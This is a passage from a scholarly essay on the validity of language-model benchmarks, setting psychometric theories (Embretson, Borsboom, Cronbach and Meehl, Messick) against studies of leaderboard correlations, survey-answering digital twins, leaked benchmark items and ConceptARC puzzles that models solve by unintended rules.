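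The evidence that the design changed the test's correlations is weak. Embretson calls the SLAT's relationship to linguistic coding "much lower" but reports no test of the difference between the two loadings. She could have constrained the loadings to be equal and checked how much worse the model fitted. If we treat the loadings as ordinary correlations from groups of 97 and 90, they differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

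The loadings also match the raw correlations poorly. Embretson uses the deciphering test to identify the linguistic factor, which she specifies as uncorrelated with the spatial factors. In her model, a folding test can correlate with the deciphering test only through its linguistic loading, so the DAT-S should correlate with the deciphering test about 1.6 times as strongly as the SLAT does. In the data, the DAT-S had the slightly weaker correlation. The software fits all the correlations at once, so the difference in loadings presumably comes more from the other seven reference tests.

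The factor may not be linguistic, either. Scores on the deciphering test correlated at 0.36 with each of verbal analogies, paper folding and cube comparison, so the factor might partly be a general talent for puzzles. The study better supports a broader claim, that spatial tests share something with the deciphering test that verbal reasoning doesn't account for. The case that the SLAT discourages verbal strategies rests mainly on how Embretson built the items and on her earlier models of their difficulty and response times.

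### How the population affects the correlations

Embretson foresaw that a change of process might hardly show in the correlations, because ability tests nearly all correlate positively with one another. A simple model shows what else matters. Suppose that a person's score on a folding test is aS + bV, where S is her skill at mental folding, V is her skill at verbal description, and the weights a and b depend on how people solve the items. If the two skills are uncorrelated, the score correlates with verbal skill at

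$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_V}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma_S^2 + b^2\sigma_V^2}}$$

where each σ is now the standard deviation of a skill in the group tested. The weights belong to construct representation, so nomothetic span depends on it. If new items stop people from using verbal descriptions, b falls to zero and the correlation disappears.

But the standard deviations depend on the population tested. With equal weights and equal standard deviations, the correlation between verbal skill and scores is 0.71. In a group whose verbal skill varies only half as much, perhaps because a university selected them for it, the correlation is 0.45, although everyone solves the items as before. If everyone tested had the same verbal skill, scores couldn't vary with it, however much of it the items required.

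Two measures can also correlate when they have no process in common. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size correlates with reading scores because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. A psychologist who knew only the correlation couldn't tell whether the two measures shared a process.

### When the test-takers are language models

Size affects language models' test scores much as age affects children's. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Developers train models of very different sizes on similar data by similar methods, and the larger ones do better at most tasks. Scores on two benchmarks may therefore rise together across models even if they depend on separate mechanisms.

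Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, investigated this using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so the models are well behind current ones.

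Size alone can't explain the correlations between task scores. If two tasks shared only their dependence on size, their scores would correlate at roughly the product of their correlations with size. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Even two tasks at the top of that range would correlate at only about 0.5, below the observed average.

What remains could come from shared ability or from other common causes. Two models trained on the same web pages, or two slightly adjusted copies of the same model, will tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The leaderboard's 4,576 models had only 64 architectures. Ilić and Gignac, who analysed an earlier state of the leaderboard in 2024, cut 3,862 models to 591 because so many were redundant. Kearns dropped only the 181 models with incomplete results, which left 4,395, but the number of independent models is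 probably much smaller.

Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the leaderboard's tasks by abilities from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a model with a general factor, which they called artificial general ability and which accounted for about 66% of the variance. Kearns suspects that such a factor is largely a proxy for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the BIG-Bench Hard scores also gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

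Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of the abilities:

$$x = Lf + e, \qquad f = w\log n + \varepsilon$$

Here x is a model's list of task scores, f its abilities, L the loadings, n the model's number of parameters, w the effect of size on each ability, and e and ε are errors. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between ability and success, like that in the Rasch model but with a correction for guessing. In this analysis the dominant factor is replaced by two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%.

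Rescaling the scores seems to account for most of this change, although the thesis presents it as the removal of a proxy for size. When Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, the three largest factors had almost the same shares as in the full model (41%, 37% and 14%). In the full model, all three still correlate with size. The single dominant factor may have come partly from fitting straight lines to curved relationships, so its presence or absence is a poor guide to whether the models share an ability.

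Whether testers should remove the effect of size is also debatable. If larger models are better at reasoning, adjusting for size removes some of the differences in reasoning ability, just as adjusting for age would hide much of what children learn between five and twelve. Kearns avoids that error by treating size as a cause of ability. But the correlations still can't show whether greater size improves one ability used in all nineteen tasks or a separate ability for each task.

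There is reason to credit models with a specifically mathematical ability only if their scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with their scores on a geography quiz. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found no such pattern among benchmarks assigned the same concept. Even if it had, shared mathematical training data could explain the stronger correlation.

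The available models are also an unusual population because, as Kearns points out, companies may release only those that do well in internal testing, and the set changes much faster than a human population does. By the formula for the folding test, a correlation can change when the set of models changes, even if no individual model works differently.

These doubts matter less for an outcome definition. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and predicted the scores of the top fifth of models on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model, 1.47 with a simpler statistical summary of the scores, and 3.56 with the models' size alone. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), but both predicted much better than size alone. So, at least within this group of models, scores on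 some tasks help predict scores on others, whatever the cause.

### Digital twins

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) applies both of Embretson's concepts to language models that answer surveys in place of people. A digital twin, in this paper, is a model that receives information about a real person, such as her answers to earlier questions, and then answers new questions as she would. One model can thus simulate thousands of test-takers, each with a human counterpart.

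Zhang and Ma studied nomothetic span by having four models answer a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits as simulated twins of people from an American survey. They then compared how trait scores correlated with other psychological scales in the people and in their twins. The correlation patterns were most similar when the prompt contained everything available about the person, and nearly as similar when it contained only the answers most relevant to the traits. They were much less similar when it contained only demographic details such as age and sex.

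Although the correlations were similar, the questionnaire did not work the same way for people and twins. Zhang and Ma measured how closely each item is tied to the other items for its trait. In every comparison between people and twins, some of these ties differed, and the difference was significant for more than half of the items. In a second dataset, with 702 people and another questionnaire, fewer than half of the items differed. Zhang and Ma conclude that twins' trait scores are not interchangeable with people's.

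Some of the agreement in nomothetic span may come directly from the prompts. Suppose a prompt describes a woman who often feels lonely and seldom goes out, and the model gives her a low extraversion score. Across many twins, extraversion will then correlate with loneliness much as it does among people. The model can produce this correlation using only information about which answers usually go together, so the correlation is not evidence that the model itself is sociable or unsociable.

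Zhang and Ma first examine construct representation through word associations. They built networks from the words that people and three language models produced in response to the same cues, and found that fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and model networks. This is evidence that the models associate words differently from people. But construct representation, in Embretson's sense, concerns how a test-taker gets from an item to an answer, which word associations don't reveal. The result also can't explain the differences found in the personality questionnaires, because four other models filled those in.

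Zhang and Ma's study of human biases is closer to what Embretson had in mind, because many of its experiments change a feature of the item and look for a change in the answer. For instance, people who have just considered an arbitrary number tend to shift their estimate of how many countries Africa has towards that number. The models hardly reacted to such numbers and often retrieved the correct figure of 54, which one of them gave 99.95% of the time. This suggests that the models reach their answers differently from people. Of 16 effects present in the human sample, the six models reproduced between 5 and 11.

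The same study shows why a tester should separate correlations within a person from correlations across people. The twins matched people's answers with an average accuracy of 68% to 72% over 17 tasks, depending on the model. Zhang and Ma found medium to large correlations when they compared each person's answers across questions with those of the person's twin. When they instead compared answers to each question across people, most correlations were below 0.3, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answering would give. Twins that all gave the average person's answers would produce much the same contrast, since their answers would reflect which answers are popular but not who gives them.

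Experiments that vary the items have a practical advantage for AI, because a researcher can run them on a single model. She can give it thousands of sums in which the number of digits and the need to carry vary independently, and estimate how much each demand lowers its success rate. To correlate two benchmarks, she needs a set of models, and the correlation depends on which ones she includes.

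## The causal theory of validity

Embretson included both the processes behind test answers and the correlations between tests in validation research. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that correlations with other attributes are the wrong thing to study. In their theory, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Bathroom scales are valid for weight because people have weights, and a heavier person compresses the spring further. A folding test is valid for skill at mental rotation if people differ in that skill and the differences cause some to score higher.

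Validation research then has to explain how the attribute affects the scores. For the folding test, this is a question about construct representation: how does skill at rotation lead a person to the right box? If Borsboom and colleagues are right, nobody can validate a benchmark as a measure of reasoning without some account of how reasoning produces the answers. Testers who prefer outcome definitions would have to either study processes or stop calling their scores measurements.

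### Why correlations are not enough

Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the case against correlations in more detail. During a storm, the loudness of the thunder and the brightness of the lightning rise and fall together because both depend on the size of the discharge and its distance from the observer. Even if they correlated perfectly, someone recording the thunder would not be measuring brightness. Similarly, bathroom scales do not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80 by Borsboom's figure. That correlation is higher than the average of 0.64 that Kearns found between pairs of tasks on the language-model leaderboard.

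A valid test can also show no correlation with the attribute. Suppose a carpenter measures a hundred rods of exactly the same length with an accurate metre stick. Any variation in his readings comes from small errors, so the readings don't correlate with length, but the stick still measures length. A causal claim still holds in such cases because it is conditional. If the rods differed in length, the readings would differ too.

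These examples show that validity and correlation are different. Correlations can still be useful evidence, and Borsboom agrees that they sometimes indicate causes.

Borsboom also concludes that validity has no degrees. Differences in the attribute either cause differences in the scores or they don't, and how precisely the test measures the attribute is a separate question. This makes the causal condition easy to meet. One can judge the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass, but if a gardener mows half the lawn, the height also measures whether the grass has been mown. Likewise, he says, an intelligence test may be valid for intelligence and is certainly also valid for dyslexia, since dyslexia affects the score.

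Suppose that 95% of the variation in a benchmark's scores comes from which models saw the answers in training, and 5% from how well they reason. Under the causal theory, the benchmark is valid for both reasoning and exposure to the answers. Borsboom's remedy is to choose test-takers who don't differ in the unwanted attribute, or to block its effect, which developers could do by writing new items. This is sound advice, but a user told only that the benchmark was valid for reasoning would be badly misled about what a high score means.

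### Networks of laws

Borsboom argues mainly against the account in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which is based on the nomological network. In this account, explaining what an attribute is means stating the laws that connect it with other attributes and with observable things. Temperature, for example, first meant how hot things feel. Its meaning became more exact as physicists related the height of a mercury column to melting points and gas pressure, and eventually to the motion of molecules.

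Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. In the example, further studies find that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl think this pattern makes it fairly safe to reject ambition as the explanation.

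Borsboom objects that psychology's networks are too loose to single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many things qualify, perhaps including years of schooling. He adds that expected and observed correlations can match even if the attribute doesn't exist. If such a match were enough for validity, someone could consistently say that a test measures attitudes to nuclear energy and that there are no attitudes.

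Cronbach and Meehl concede the looseness, saying that psychologists don't yet know precisely what anxiety is because they are still discovering the laws that involve it. Their text is more ambiguous about existence than the objection suggests. They define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", which sounds like a cause, and Borsboom himself notes that early readers interpreted the paper in opposite ways. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people take the test. One such study found that a Navy aptitude test involved two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

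Their account has one clear practical advantage in that it tries to estimate how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and her creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in her scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60², or 36%, is relevant, so the relevant share lies between 36% and 84%. The user of the benchmark with leaked answers needs an estimate like this, even though it would change with the set of models tested.

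Cronbach and Meehl add that public validation is impossible unless people accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Two researchers are in the same position if one defines reasoning by its results and the other by its method.

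### Validating the reading of a score

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of how a test's scores are interpreted, rather than of the test itself. He called it an "integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on scores. Kane developed this into an argument-based approach, in which a tester lays out the steps from score to conclusion and defends each one. NCME's definition of validity belongs to the same tradition.

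Borsboom thinks this approach confuses truth with evidence. For him, validity is like a defendant's guilt, which doesn't depend on the strength of the case against him. His example is a test with one instruction, to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" has excellent support, but the test is obviously not valid.

A follower of Messick could reply that Messick never meant interpretations of that kind. Borsboom answers that the only relevant interpretations then have the form "test X measures attribute Y", and that to call such an interpretation valid is just to call it true. *Validity and Truth*, an earlier paper by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, accepted this equation and asked what "measures" means. It concluded that theories of measurement give different answers and that neither logic nor evidence forces a choice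 among them, so the meaning of validity is partly indeterminate. Borsboom withdrew that conclusion in the preface to his dissertation, where he treats measurement as causal on the grounds that a causal assumption is the only thing all measurement procedures share.

But people also interpret scores without claiming to measure an attribute. "This model will answer about 90% of questions like these correctly" is a prediction, and a tester can support it without claiming that anything inside the model caused the score. The argument-based approach covers such claims, while the causal theory doesn't treat them as questions of validity. The two may therefore compete less than Borsboom's criticism suggests. Freiesleben, a philosopher of science whose objections to the causal theory come up below, cites Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009) for the proposal that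 the accounts are complementary.

### Whether an outcome-defined ability causes anything

A pupil who reliably gives correct sums has the outcome-defined ability to add. This is a fact about her, so the ability exists in an ordinary sense, but it is harder to see how it could cause her score.

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, writes an observed score X as

$$X = T + E, \qquad T = \mathbb{E}[X]$$

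Here E is error and T, the "true score", is the average score the person would get over imagined repetitions of the test. Borsboom and colleagues point out that if we identify intelligence with the true score on an intelligence test, the test measures intelligence by definition, just as every other test measures its own true score. An average can't cause the scores it averages. The same goes for the average score that defines a capability in *The Master Key Hypothesis*.

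However, an outcome definition usually covers more than the items on one test, which keeps it from being trivial. A test that contains only sums without carries doesn't represent all sums of two two-digit numbers. A good test represents the full range of items because it samples them well. Opinion polls work the same way. A thousand voters can tell us about the electorate because pollsters chose them suitably, not because the national result causes their answers.

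Cronbach and Meehl allow for outcome-defined constructs. In what they call content validity, the tester accepts a range of content as defining the variable and samples from it systematically. They also describe constructs that merely summarise a cluster of behaviour, including parts nobody has observed yet. Borsboom suggests that the causal reading extends to sampling, because differences across the whole range lead to differences on the sample. That stretches the word "cause", since the test items are themselves part of the range. On an addition test, whatever a pupil knows about adding explains both why she gets 47 + 38 right and why she would get most of the other sums right, but the second doesn't cause the first.

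Borsboom's treatment of socioeconomic status fits outcome-defined capabilities better. Researchers calculate a person's status from indicators such as salary, education and neighbourhood, so the indicators determine the status and not the reverse. He calls this indexing and thinks the choice of indicators is a matter of convention and usefulness. A benchmark that averages scores in law, medicine and chemistry looks like such an index, though its developers can still ask whether each chemistry item tests chemistry.

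Kane also accepts variables that testers define by their measuring operations, provided that nobody tacitly adds a theoretical claim. "Accuracy on these 8,100 sums" meets this condition. If a developer renames the same number "numerical reasoning" and uses it to explain why a model does well in accountancy, she has added a causal claim and needs evidence for it.

The causal theory has to explain differences in test-takers' scores by differences in a single attribute. Defining the ability as whatever inside a test-taker makes them succeed does not meet this requirement. Something of that kind surely exists and affects the score, but the cause is different in each test-taker: column addition in one pupil, rounding and correcting in the shopkeeper, and a table in the machine.

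### Causes of differences and causes within a person

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) had already examined what a cause of differences between people implies about any one person. It starts from the remark that Einstein would not have found E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. The remark treats intelligence as something that acted in Einstein, but psychologists usually study intelligence by comparing many people at one time.

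Suppose that 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer a certain item correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest never. One sitting of the test gives the same data either way. To find out which is true, a psychologist would have to give John the item repeatedly, wiping his memory each time. The assumption that the model describes individuals as well as populations is called local homogeneity, and it doesn't follow from the model's other assumptions. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the standard models provide almost no information about what happens within a person.

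Borsboom keeps the causal theory but limits it to the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores. He denies that a person's intelligence causes that person's score, and he prefers to say nothing about individuals.

This is hard to reconcile with the demand to explain how the attribute comes to affect the scores, because each score comes from one person's answers. There is no conflict if everyone uses the same process and differs only in how well it works. Among pupils who all add in columns, for example, differences in how reliably they carry cause differences in their scores, and each pupil carries. The conflict arises when people use different strategies. Ann folds the boxes in her head and Ben describes them in words, so they belong to a population in which rotation skill explains some differences in scores and verbal skill explains others. There may be no single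 attribute that explains why Ann outscores Ben on a particular test, and a factor that summarises everyone's scores cannot show what either of them did.

Process definitions concern what a test-taker does, so they require more than a cause of differences between test-takers. As the 2003 article notes, a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about individuals has to include individual processes in the model.

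With language models, she can at least run the experiment that is impossible with John. A model with fixed parameters retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software stores it. She can therefore give one model the same item in a thousand separate conversations and see whether it succeeds in 70% of them or in all or none. The result depends partly on how much randomness she allows in the model's word selection, so she has to fix that setting first. The success rate is still an outcome, so it can show that the model's behaviour varies but not what produces the variation.

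### Some process, not necessarily a human one

The causal theory does not require an attribute to work as it does in people. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one both measure temperature, although heat expands the mercury in the first and may change an electrical resistance in the second. Any restriction on the process comes from the definition of the attribute.

A test of two-digit addition measures how reliably pupils carry if they add in columns. It doesn't measure this in models that add the way Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to, because they have no carrying step whose reliability could vary. The test might measure how accurately those models estimate the rough size of a sum, but not how accurately the pupils do.

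Borsboom thinks that a test's validity should generally stay the same from one population to another, but he makes an exception for such cases, where the attribute affects scores in one population and not in the other. Any human test that developers give to models could fall under this exception. So the claim that a test is valid for carrying is incomplete unless it includes who or what is taking the test.

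### Freiesleben's objections

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the causal theory is a poor basis for research on language models. Human reasoning plausibly corresponds to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways we associate with reasoning in people. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the attribute exists.

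This requirement is stronger than that of Borsboom's theory in its limited form, which makes no claim about intelligence inside John. By that limited standard, a researcher could claim only that differences in reasoning between models cause differences in their scores. But she would have little reason to call the cause "reasoning", because correlations alone can't separate reasoning from other common causes, such as size and training data. Freiesleben's doubt about whether the attribute exists therefore becomes a doubt about which attribute the researcher has found.

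A defender of the causal theory might accept that nobody can validly measure the capabilities of language models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because capability terms help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. His objection does limited damage to the theory, since developers would only have to stop claiming that they had measured something. They could publish the same scores as an index, and users could make the same predictions from them.

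Alternatively, the defender might identify a capability with the behaviour itself. Freiesleben answers that behaviours generally don't cause one another. For example, doing well on questions about other people's beliefs doesn't cause a model to solve logic puzzles. That leaves only statistical relations between behaviours, which makes the theory much the same as Cronbach and Meehl's.

Freiesleben prefers their account from the start, and he thinks it suits language models better than people because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same models, while psychologists struggle to give the same participants dozens of tests. Researchers can therefore build a much richer network for models. He is right that tests are easier to add, but adding them doesn't fix the shortage of independent models, which was the more serious problem with the leaderboard that Kearns studied.

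He also argues that agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition, since any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations. Cronbach and Meehl mention an exception, where two tests of the same construct correlate weakly because some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, a habit of writing long answers might help a model on a benchmark that a human grades and hurt it on one that requires an exact match. Scores on the two could then correlate weakly even if both depended on reasoning.

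The strongest defence of the causal theory comes from interpretability research, which investigates the computations inside models. Anthropic's researchers swapped one last-digit feature for another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model's prediction changed as expected. Psychologists can rarely alter a supposed cause in this way, such as a person's skill at carrying. Freiesleben accepts that such findings may partly support a realist view of capabilities, but notes that they mostly concern narrow matters such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He would want robust links between internal structures and the behaviour we associate with complex capabilities like reasoning before being convinced.

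Even for addition, the evidence is incomplete in another way, because the swap shows that a feature acts within one model but does not show that differences in such features explain why some models add better than others. Correlations across models describe differences between models but do not identify anything that acts within a single model. To satisfy the causal theory in full, a researcher would have to find comparable mechanisms in several models, show that weakening the mechanism lowers each model's score, and show that models with the better mechanism score higher.

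## What counts as evidence for a benchmark score under each definition

Few developers can compare mechanisms across several models, so most need other evidence for their claims about a benchmark score. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (American Educational Research Association, 2014), the main American guide to good testing practice, lists five sources: the test's content, test takers' response processes, the test's internal structure (how results on different items relate to one another), relations between its scores and other variables, and the consequences of using it. Testers first state how they interpret the scores and then collect the evidence that this interpretation needs, which may not come from all five sources.

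The table applies the list to a test of two-digit addition.

| Source of evidence | Outcome definition: gets sums right | Process definition: adds in columns and carries |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items represent the whole range of sums, with and without carries | The items call for every step of the method and are hard to answer without it |
| Response processes | The test-taker kept to the stated conditions, and the scorer read the answers correctly | The test-taker did add in columns and carry |
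| Internal structure | Results on different kinds of sum are similar enough for one average to describe them | Sums that need the same steps go together, so a pupil who carries badly fails mainly on sums with carries |
| Relations to other variables | Scores predict success on other sums, in the conditions where people will rely on it | Scores go with success on other tasks that need carrying, more than with success on tasks that don't |
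| Consequences | People who choose a system by its score get correct sums from it | Pupils whom a teacher sends for lessons in carrying, because of their scores, benefit from the lessons |

The two definitions differ most in the evidence they require about response processes, and the *Standards* gives an example for each. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, testers need to find out whether people reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that works only on those items. But a mathematical problem may have several routes to the correct solution, and some constructs concern only whether the test-taker solved it. In that case, the argument for validity doesn't include claims about response processes. A critic who objects that a benchmark lacks process evidence therefore has to show first that its developers made a claim about process.

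### Right answers by the wrong route

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two ways a test can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when an addition test has no problems that require carrying. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct reliably raises or lowers scores. Messick calls this irrelevant difficulty when it lowers them, for example when a history exam uses such difficult prose that poor readers fail questions about things they know. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a musician in a sight-reading test has already practised the piece.

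The shopkeeper's score is too high if the construct is adding in columns, because rounding and correcting gives him the benefit of irrelevant easiness. If the construct is getting sums right, he has succeeded, and an examiner who took marks off for his method would add irrelevant variance, because the scores would depend on something outside the construct.

Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious." His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which could be called irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but which American mathematics teachers include in a broader construct called mathematical power. He also argues that bad consequences count against a test's validity only if they come from one of the two faults. If a firm dismisses its bookkeepers because a test correctly showed that a model adds well, the dismissals may be bad policy, but they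 don't count against the test's validity.

### Memorised items

Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have been trained on the items and their answers. This makes its score weaker evidence under either definition, but for different reasons.

Suppose that developers build a benchmark by sampling 1,000 items fairly from a much larger range of questions. A model can solve 60% of questions in that range, and it has memorised the answers to 300 of the benchmark's items. It will score about 72%, from the 300 memorised answers and 60% of the other 700. Under an outcome definition, the 300 answers count as successes, but the score is 12 points too high as an estimate for the whole range, because the model hasn't memorised answers to the rest of it and the 300 items therefore no longer represent it. Under a process definition that excludes recall, the 300 answers don't count as successes.

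If the developers replace the leaked items, the score falls to about 60%. A tester with an outcome definition needs no further evidence, while a tester with a process definition still has to ask how the model got those 600 answers. The two also disagree about a model that has memorised the entire range, like the machine with a table of all 8,100 sums.

Bean and colleagues favour a process definition when they discuss leaked items. They write that for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct, and that memorised fragments or closely related material can also undermine a result. They add that leakage can happen without copied answers, because developers who work for years to improve their scores on one benchmark develop techniques that suit it. They recommend keeping some items secret, testing for leaks, and using programs to generate new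 items.

### What benchmark developers report

Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, 35.2% compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 32.4% gave a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

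Six aspects of validity guided the review's questions, including content, prediction and correlation with similar tests. Response processes are not among them, even though the review says that process often matters as much as the answer. Its checklist partly makes up for this omission because it includes steps for developers to test for leaks and analyse errors.

Some of the faults it describes matter even when a construct is defined only by outcomes. In 12.3% of benchmarks, the developers took items only from data that was readily available. An exam that forbids calculators, for instance, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from such an exam underrepresents the construct, so a model's score may not predict how well the model does with larger numbers.

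The review's worked example, the GSM8K word problems, shows how the choice of definition affects what a developer should fix. A model can plan a solution correctly and then make an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues suggest that the model could give its answer as an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the scoring software would evaluate. This would remove an irrelevant difficulty if the construct is reasoning, but it would hide real failures if the construct is getting word problems right, which includes doing the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K "generally valid" for performance on school mathematics questions, but want more clarity where people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

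### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule behind each answer and scored both the rule and the answer. Their puzzles come from ConceptARC, which is related to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule transforms the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 such puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

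The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. They received the puzzles either as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and they could run Python programs in some tests but not in others. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images and also wrote down their rules.

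The researchers classified the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but uses a different concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits the demonstrations by coincidence and gave a wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude and Gemini sorted the rarest colour numbers, took the second smallest, and got the right answer.

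The table shows results as a percentage of all 480 puzzles, for models that could run Python and had a medium allowance for reasoning. The middle column and the text figures in the last column are calculated from the shares that Beger and colleagues report.

| | Right answer | Right answer with intended rule | Intended rule, whatever the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60 | 44 | 46 |
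| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55 | 44 | 57 |
| o3, images | 29 | 20 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| People, images | 73 | 54 to 68 | Not known |

When the puzzles were given as text, about 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. Under an outcome definition, these answers count as fully correct, and o3 scores slightly higher than people. If the construct is solving the puzzles using the intended concepts, counting these answers as successes is a measurement error. The ranking of the models can then change too, because Claude found the intended rule as often as o3 did, despite giving far fewer right answers.

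Unintended rules also made the models less accurate. o3's answer was right about 96% of the time when it had the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it had an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. The puzzle's designers define the right answer by the intended rule, so any other rule gives the right answer only where it agrees with the intended one.

### How far the human comparison goes

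Only about 7% of people's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, and Beger and colleagues conclude that people rely on the intended concepts considerably more often than the models do. They found the same contrast in the wording of the rules, where people more often mention objects and shapes and the models more often mention cells, rows and values.

The gap could be much smaller than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify the rule for 19% of people's right answers, because it was missing or unclear. If all of those answers came from shortcuts, only 74% of people's right answers would have come from the intended rule, against 73% for o3 and 80% for Claude. If the unclassified rules were like the rest, the human figure would be 91%. The true figure is probably nearer 91%, since people who skip a question in an online study are more likely to be in a hurry than to be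 hiding a shortcut, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

People also saw images, which have no colour numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on the text version. They reply that others had inferred humanlike abstraction from high scores on that version, and that the unintended rules are enough to undermine the inference. Their reply is right, but it doesn't show that models take more shortcuts than people would on the same text.

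Even the claim that o3's answers are more accurate than people's depends on the scoring. The 73% human accuracy counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives 91% as the overall human accuracy in the original study, presumably because people could try again. Without Python, Claude scored 60% on text, but 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Unless following a format is part of the construct, that difference comes from irrelevant difficulty.

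### Images instead of text

When the models received the puzzles as images, they stated the intended rule much more often than they gave the right answer. o3 stated the rule for 40% of puzzles and answered 29% correctly, while Gemini stated it for 24% and answered 6% correctly. Many of the mistakes were in reading the image, such as misjudging the size of the grid or putting an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's solutions and 77% of Gemini's.

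So a score based only on answers overstates how often the models find the intended concept when the grids are given as text, and understates it when they are given as images. If the construct is abstract reasoning, trouble reading the image is an irrelevant difficulty, like hard prose in the history exam. For someone who wants a system that completes grids from photographs, the 6% is accurate, even though the model often found the intended concept.

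### Whether a stated rule is the rule the model used

All this assumes that the stated rules reveal something about how the models found their answers. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it. On text, the two matched in 98% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92% for Claude. They treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

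The check can't show which rule a model used when two rules produce the same grid, which is where it matters most. The intended rule and the sorting rule do this in the puzzle about the middle colour. A wrong answer can be more informative. A model that was really removing the top and bottom objects would have been unlikely to remove exactly the two that come first by size and colour number.

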